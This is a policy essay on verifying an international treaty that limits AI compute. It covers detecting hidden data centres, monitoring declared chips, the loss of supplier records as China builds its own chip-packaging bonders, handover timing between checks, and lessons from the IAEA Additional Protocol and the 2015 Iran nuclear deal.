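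The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin and comes from a single study. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images, and it found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the study apparently tested nothing between 3.2 and 10, and the real detection limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller facilities than public researchers can.

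But none of this accounts for deliberate hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. A violator could also split its chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect that a state could hide it.

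A limit set in megawatts also allows more computing power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Chips from a secret Chinese line would probably be less efficient than the best available, so a site using them would be somewhat easier to find.

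Satellite searches need no permission, but aerial searches need access to the state's airspace, and studying electricity records usually requires help from its utilities. Scher and Thiergart estimate that satellite searches could start in under a year.

Some hiding places for data centers are less worrying than they sound. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling looked feasible, but repairs would be very difficult. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and engineers can't easily replace a faulty cable inside a sealed capsule.

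An underwater data center would be hard to detect once running, but building one requires pressure vessels and specialised cable ships. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. They conclude that a violator would more likely build underground or disguise a site as ordinary industry, so searchers should probably concentrate on land.

Copying a bonder gives these searches more to find but doesn't make any of them less accurate. The sites that matter most under a strict treaty are too small for satellites to find reliably.

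### How declared chips are used

Inspectors can also monitor what declared chips are doing. This would stop a government from using its legal chips for a banned training run, though it won't reveal a secret factory. A violator would then need undeclared chips, which the checks on production could detect.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification at declared data centers. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. An article in War on the Rocks describes a joint secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

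Confirming that a chip is switched off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would need to install monitoring hardware in data centers and build a separate data center that they all trust, where software could check a state's computations without revealing its secrets.

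Some simpler methods could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart favor arranging chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' text questions but couldn't easily train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. Setting up the system might take one or two years. Better methods of training across slow connections could make this arrangement less effective.

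A more flexible option is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second, secure processor that monitors or limits what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. For a version that tracks location, they estimate another year for mass production and installation. They estimate two to five years for the more general design.

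*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that together include technical monitoring and evidence from people. The table gives the main work remaining on each layer and the likely effect on it if a state makes its own chips and tools.

| Layer | How it works | Main work remaining | Effect of domestic production |
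|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its work | Secure designs, ways to check that a chip matches its design, and adoption by chipmakers | Much weaker if verifiers don't trust the domestic chipmaker |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Suitable devices, and software to compare the data with declared work | Little change if both sides can inspect the devices |
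| Analog sensors | Meters measure signs of activity, such as power use | Better models of expected power use, tests for faked work, and tamper-proof enclosures | New chips need new measurements |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations confidentially | Protection from the employer and the state | More staff know about production, but fewer of them are abroad |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Agreement on whom inspectors may question and about what | As above |
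| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard to judge from public information | More companies and sites to watch |

The network taps and sensors also need small, secure computing clusters that both sides trust to analyze the results. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for expert teams to try to defeat each system before states rely on it. When they wrote, little or no work was being done on most of the specific research problems. Funding was also small for technology that would have to withstand a major government's attempts to defeat it. They identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the tamper-proof enclosures and processors described above, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

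Baker and colleagues designed each layer to address every part of the verification problem, including hidden data centers, but the technical layers can do that only if they start with known chips. A chip can't be used to detect violations if its maker left out the security features, and inspectors can't track a chip from a factory they don't know about. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips designed to block banned work can't protect a treaty until someone finds the factories. A secret production line would therefore create the same gap in all three technical layers, leaving whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as the ways to discover the line.

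### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal a violation at any stage, from building a bonder to training a model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that verifiers could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies in under a year. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip production, which would take a similar time to set up. Verifiers would have reason to investigate if several HBM engineers suddenly moved to an obscure company.

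The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Suppose 100 people understand that a packaging line violates the treaty, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. If careful vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones.

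A whistleblower also needs a safe way to talk to inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. If everyone at a plant attends these meetings, no one looks suspicious for going. The government could still punish whistleblowers or their families after a leak, so other states might have to offer them a home.

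Interviews and whistleblower programs need the state's cooperation, but intelligence agencies can work without it. Their findings are harder to use in a treaty, because an agency may refuse to share its source and other countries may doubt its claims. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely partly on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each has a strong interest in exposing the other's violations.

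Copying does affect these checks. Hanmi's engineers can speak freely about a customer when they get home, whereas Naura's engineers live under the government that might be cheating. But a domestic supply chain also involves more people who might notice something strange. That advantage could shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect that data centers would still need some people to build and maintain them, and the same is probably true of chip plants for now.

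### Replacing each function of supplier records

Supplier records serve several purposes, and no single check can serve all of them. The lead times below come from Scher and Thiergart. They give none for toolmakers or individual tools, so the lead times for those are their closest comparable estimate.

| Function of supplier records | Best substitute | Time to set up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
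| Count the bonders in a state | Declarations by domestic toolmakers, checked at their gates | Up to two years | An undeclared toolmaker |
| Trace each bonder to an address | Inspections of declared plants and toolmakers' laboratories | Under a year | The owner can move a machine between visits |
| Point to an undeclared packaging line | Accounting for memory and processor dies | Under a year to begin | Very small thefts, or a secret source of dies |
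| Warn of a violation before any chips exist | Intelligence, supported by records of foreign parts | Under a year for intelligence; one to three years for parts | A small indoor project may leave few signs |
| Get foreign service engineers into a plant regularly | Resident inspectors | Under a year | The state can restrict their movements |
| Provide evidence that the suspected state can't alter or withhold | None | – | Intelligence and foreign parts records fill only part of the gap |

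The lack of a substitute matters most if relations break down. A government that expelled inspectors would stop the counts at its toolmakers and chip plants on the same day, but Hanmi would still have its old invoices. Parties could have inspectors' counts and camera footage sent to a secure archive abroad as they are collected, so that a state that later left the treaty couldn't rewrite that evidence. The archive still wouldn't show whether the state had declared all its toolmakers.

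## How a treaty can provide for erosion

Some substitutes for supplier records take years to set up, and the records may stop being useful before the substitutes are ready. If the parties wait for proof that a state has copied a bonder, they will probably start work on the substitutes too late. The treaty should specify when work on each substitute begins, what evidence can bring that date forward, and which duties remain if a party leaves.

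### The handover rule

A handover is the planned move from an eroding check to others that can do its work. The latest safe time to begin is:

latest start = early percentile of the time the old check has left − the substitute's lead time − overlap

During the overlap, both checks run so that inspectors can test the new one against the old. Suppose Hanmi's records show 40 bonders at a memory plant and a new inspection team counts only 36. Either the team missed four or the plant has moved them. Once the plant also has domestic bonders, Hanmi's records no longer give inspectors a total to compare with.

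In the lognormal example, the 10th-percentile time to indigenization is three years for a copying program that begins at signature. With a two-year lead time and a one-year overlap, 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so work on the substitute must start on the day of signature. With a four-year lead time, it should have started two years before signature.

| Age of the copying program at signature | Time left (10th percentile) | Latest start, one-year lead time | Latest start, two-year lead time | Latest start, four-year lead time |
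|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3 years | 1 year after signature | At signature | 2 years before |
| 1 year | 2 years | At signature | 1 year before | 3 years before |
| 3 years | 5 months | 1 year 7 months before | 2 years 7 months before | 4 years 7 months before |

China is closest to the bottom row. If its program began in autumn 2026 and the parties sign in late 2029, work on a two-year substitute should start by spring 2027, and work on a four-year substitute should have started by spring 2025. Naura's bonder suggests that the program began before autumn 2026, which would make both dates earlier.

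Governments can do some of the work before they have a treaty. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence in which the United States and China begin research on verification in the first stage, test ways of checking chip use in the third, and bring the full agreement into effect in the fourth. Governments could likewise test counting equipment as it leaves toolmakers' factories before an agreement takes effect.

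An interim measure has to cover any gap that remains. If the parties wait until signature to start work on a substitute that takes four years, even a brand-new copying program has a 34% chance of succeeding before the substitute is ready, and a program already three years old has an 89% chance. The best interim measure for bonders is probably accounting for memory dies at known plants, which inspectors could begin within a year. Article VI of the draft treaty contains a blunter measure, which requires a facility to stop making AI chips until acceptable tracking is in place. That gives a party a strong reason to get its plants ready for inspection, but it does nothing about plants nobody knows about.

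### Fixed dates and triggers

A handover can begin on a fixed date or when a particular event occurs, such as a factory's acceptance of a domestic bonder for production. That event comes too late to start anything with a long lead time. If a substitute check takes two years to set up, the gap is two years even if inspectors hear of the acceptance the same day, and three and a half years if they hear 18 months late. In the earlier example of a secret production line, the violator needed four years to get from a copied bonder to 100,000 undeclared chips, so the longer gap would use up almost all the warning time. The acceptance is useful only for switching on a check that inspectors have already set up.

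An earlier event, such as a bonder's first trial at a customer, gives more time but also more false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a toolmaker is within a year of a working bonder, and that inspectors raise an alarm in 80% of the cases where it is and 20% of the cases where it isn't. True alarms then occur in 8% of all cases and false alarms in 18%, so about 69% of alarms are false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a few extra visits, but not if it leads to sanctions. The extra visits could end after six months if inspectors find no working tool.

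The parties will also argue about whether the event has happened. They could easily disagree, for example, about what Naura means by "application stage". A better trigger is something inspectors can see, such as a domestic bonder that has spent 90 days in a declared chip plant. Some of those machines won't work properly, so the handover may start too early, but that would do less harm than starting it too late.

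Triggers also give a state a reason to hide its success if that would bring more inspections, or to exaggerate it if that would bring concessions. A fixed date weakens both motives because the inspections come whether or not the state succeeds.

The safest rule is probably a fixed date that evidence can bring forward. In the example, a date three years after signature leaves a 10% chance that the copy comes before that date. If inspectors recognise half of those early copies in time, the risk falls to 5%. The copying state could ask to postpone the date only if it let inspectors into its toolmakers to confirm that none has a working machine.

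The choice also depends on the tool. A Chinese bonder has already reached a customer, so waiting for a trigger makes little sense there. China may not use its own EUV machines commercially until well into the 2030s, so a trigger such as the first working chips from a domestic EUV machine could spare the parties years of unnecessary inspections.

### Five clauses, compared with the MIRI draft

In plain words, a treaty would need something like the following:

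1. **Declaration.** Each party lists every site that builds, rebuilds or tests the listed equipment, and reports the serial number and location of each machine, including prototypes.
2. **Wider inspections.** On the handover date, or earlier if a domestic tool has spent 90 days in a declared plant, inspectors gain access to toolmakers' gates and to records of dies. This needs no further vote.
3. **Review.** Every year, a technical panel estimates how long each equipment check has left and recalculates the handover dates.
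4. **Equipment list.** The treaty's technical body can add a tool to the list. The addition takes effect after 60 days unless the governing council agrees by consensus to reject it.
5. **Withdrawal.** A party that leaves goes on declaring its tools and admitting inspectors for a set period, and the treaty body keeps all the records it has collected.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains parts of these clauses, but it relies heavily on agreement between Washington and Beijing.

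| Clause | What the draft has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Monitoring of "key inputs" to chip production; approval of equipment transfers | A duty to declare the manufacture of tools |
| Wider inspections | A halt to production at plants without acceptable tracking | Automatic access to toolmakers |
| Review | A conference every three years | A yearly estimate for each tool |
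| Equipment list | The technical body can propose changes | A way around a veto |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice; removal or disabling of chips and chipmaking equipment | Continued declarations and inspections after the state has left |

The missing declaration matters most when a company builds a bonder for its own factory, because the company has no transfer to report. Another article partly fills this gap by restricting research that advances the manufacture of AI chips, which the technical body could monitor or ban. But it is unclear whether copying a bonder that Hanmi already sells would count as an advance.

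In an emergency, the draft lets the director-general, who heads the technical body, immediately change the limits on training, the size of clusters that parties must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days. These powers don't cover equipment. If inspectors discovered a new type of bonder, either the United States or China could stop the technical body from adding it to the equipment the treaty covers.

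Inspections of suspected sites have the same weakness, because they need consensus on the Executive Council. Either China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The draft does give both governments everything the technical body collects, so each can reach its own conclusions even if the council is deadlocked.

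Three years is also a long time between reviews. Scher and colleagues shortened the interval from the five years common in other treaties and say it may need to be even shorter. If the copying program was already three years old at signature, there is a 77% chance that a copy exists by the first review conference.

The withdrawal terms require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and leave it exposed to "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. But a state that had secretly built its own bonders could hand over only the foreign bonders listed in the records and keep its own. This is another reason to require states to declare their toolmaking from the start.

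### The Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors already have a version of the declaration clause. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its account of the reforms that followed that it had until then focused mainly on what states declared. Its board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

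The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires states to declare each place that carries out any of 15 activities, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges, and the scale of the work there. States update these declarations every year and also report exports quarterly. Mayhew's *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2023) describes the 15 activities as key chokepoints on the way to weapons material. A duty to declare bonder manufacture would work in much the same way.

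But access to these workshops is limited. Inspectors can visit to resolve a question or an inconsistency, usually with 24 hours' notice, but the protocol bars them from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A state that can't provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. An AI treaty that relied on regular counts at toolmakers' factories would need to give inspectors broader access.

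The declarations have still been useful. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) reports that analysts use export reports and other trade data to work out when activities started or stopped. Some of these timelines have contradicted other information the agency had received. An exporter's report can also reveal something about a buyer that has no protocol of its own.

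The power to update the equipment lists has worked badly. The drafters expected regular changes and made them fairly easy. The board can amend the lists on the advice of a group of experts, and changes take effect for every state four months later. By 2023, nobody had formally proposed a change. Over roughly the same period, nuclear suppliers had made more than a dozen revisions to the export list on which the protocol's equipment list was based. Mayhew describes an entry for reactor pumps that still refers to an outdated engineering standard, which could lead states to report the wrong pumps. Goodman and Stern say the long delay has made the first amendment look like a significant hurdle.

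The negotiators also left out some disputed items, including facilities for recovering tritium, a material used in some nuclear weapons. Their chairman pointed out that the board could add such items later, but it has never done so. An AI treaty should therefore settle whether bonders are on the list before anyone signs, and it should require each yearly review to end in a decision. It could also define the equipment by what it does, such as joining memory dies at a given spacing, so that covering a new model wouldn't require an amendment.

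Many states have joined the protocol, but some have refused. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states without nuclear weapons that had the protocol in force at the end of 2024, and 47 that had only the basic safeguards agreement. Algeria signed the protocol in 2018 but had not yet brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Argentina had not signed it, according to a table updated in 2024 in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021).

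States with nuclear weapons accepted much narrower duties. In its protocol, the UK government (2024) agrees to declare equipment manufacture only where that manufacture is linked to the fuel cycle of a state without nuclear weapons. The same approach would be useless for AI chips, because the states with the most advanced toolmakers are the ones that most need monitoring under a treaty.

### The 2015 Iran agreement

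The nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers came closer to a planned handover, because its checks had different durations. The controls on Iran's nuclear purchases were due to end ten years after the deal's adoption, when the UN Security Council resolution behind them expired. The surveillance of Iran's own centrifuge production was due to end much later. That is the right order for a state learning to make its own equipment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the planned durations of the other checks.

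| Check | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of nuclear-related purchases | 10 years | Ended when UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge-part production | 20 years | Iran stopped it in February 2021 |
| Monitoring of the uranium supply | 25 years | Iran stopped it in February 2021 |
| Additional Protocol | Permanent | Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021 |

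Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, even for about a year after the United States left in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and in 2021 it ended the extra monitoring. The checks meant to last 20 and 25 years had each operated for about five years.

Iran let some of the agency's cameras keep recording but withheld the footage, and in 2022 it had many of them removed. The agency later said it could no longer account for Iran's production of centrifuges and their main parts. If the recordings had gone straight to an archive abroad, inspectors would at least have had the footage from before the cameras were removed.

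Staggered durations therefore offered little protection, because all the checks depended on the same political bargain. Iran's older safeguards agreement, a separate treaty, lasted longer and kept inspectors at the declared enrichment plants until the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, after which Iran suspended cooperation. An AI treaty could put tool declarations in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over training limits wouldn't automatically end them.

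The deal also had an automatic clause. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. An automatic clause can give inspectors the legal right to enter a toolmaker's factory without another vote, but they can still be refused entry.

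### How much verification is enough

The handover rule needs an early percentile, but negotiators cannot calculate which one to choose. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a similar problem in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

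A similar argument over percentiles might matter less than it seems. In the lognormal example, planning with the 25th percentile instead of the 5th makes the handover date only about a year later, moving it from 2.7 years to 3.7 before subtracting the lead time and overlap. Uncertainty about when the copying program began could easily move it by more. The negotiators would do better to argue about the start date, because evidence can help establish it.

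Daley mainly worries that attempts to solve one verification problem make another worse. Access that reassures one side also helps it spy on the other, which then restricts what inspectors can see. These restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty use to demand still more access. Better AI makes this cycle harder to control because it can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when inspectors collected it.

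Daley writes about monitoring large training runs, but the same thing could happen at a memory plant. To account for dies, inspectors would need to know how many CXMT makes and how many fail, and companies guard such figures closely. Critics in Washington could say that China might be diverting thousands of dies if CXMT withheld the figures, while critics in Beijing could say that the inspections were helping Micron if CXMT shared them. Counting crates at a toolmaker's gate is a better place to begin because it reveals much less commercial information.

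One of Daley's remedies is to design each check to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a party is complying, and to let the inspected party see what inspectors keep. A sealed counter in a bonder could report only whether the number of joints matched the plant's declared output. Even this would leak some information over time, and Daley accepts that nobody has shown such a system to be safe against a determined state. The Additional Protocol has a simpler version, called managed access, which lets a state shield sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

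Daley also suggests joint tests with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent repetition, so that each new doubt doesn't reopen the whole argument. For a bonder treaty, a team could try to remove 1,000 dies from a cooperating plant without the inspectors noticing. Scientists spent two decades on comparable work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The handover dates above leave far less time, so the tests would have to be small and start soon.

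### What to offer a state that no longer needs suppliers

A state has least reason to accept more inspection just after it has copied a tool, because its suppliers can no longer threaten to cut it off. Since 2011, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally sold enrichment technology only to states with an Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent. This gives a state little incentive to sign the protocol if it can already enrich uranium itself. Argentina and Brazil developed their own enrichment technology, and neither has signed. They have other reasons too, including an inspection system they run together, but their example suggests that it is risky to wait until a state has copied a tool before negotiating access.

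The parties should therefore agree on the wider inspections while the copying state still wants something from suppliers. China may already be close to no longer needing foreign bonders, but it can't yet make its own lithography machines. A single agreement covering both tools would let supplier states use China's need for lithography machines to win access to its bonder makers.

Negotiators could also make inspection a condition of using domestic tools lawfully. The treaty could replace Washington's veto over sales between Chinese companies with automatic permission for any bonder that the toolmaker declares and inspectors can count. China could then use machines it has spent heavily to develop, and inspectors would learn where they are. The Executive Council could also set a higher limit on annual chip production for parties whose toolmakers allow inspection, although this would make a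 small diversion easier to hide.

It would also help if parties agreed to buy bonders only from toolmakers that report their sales, since toolmakers that want foreign customers would then have a reason to report. Inspections would have to be mutual, because Beijing is unlikely to let foreigners count machines at Naura unless its own inspectors can do the same at toolmakers in the United States and its allies. Those companies would have to give up some secrecy, but the inspections would also give China its first independent evidence that nobody was equipping a secret American factory.

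None of this would satisfy a government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent. Daley makes the same point about warning in general, which appeals to a state that fears falling behind but much less to one that expects to win. A government that does want the treaty needs dependable benefits. Iran accepted cameras in its centrifuge workshops in return for sanctions relief, but a single US election led to the end of that relief. Permission to use domestic bonders is a more credible offer because a foreign government would find it harder to take away. For the same reason, threatening to withdraw it would put less pressure on China if it later expelled the inspectors.
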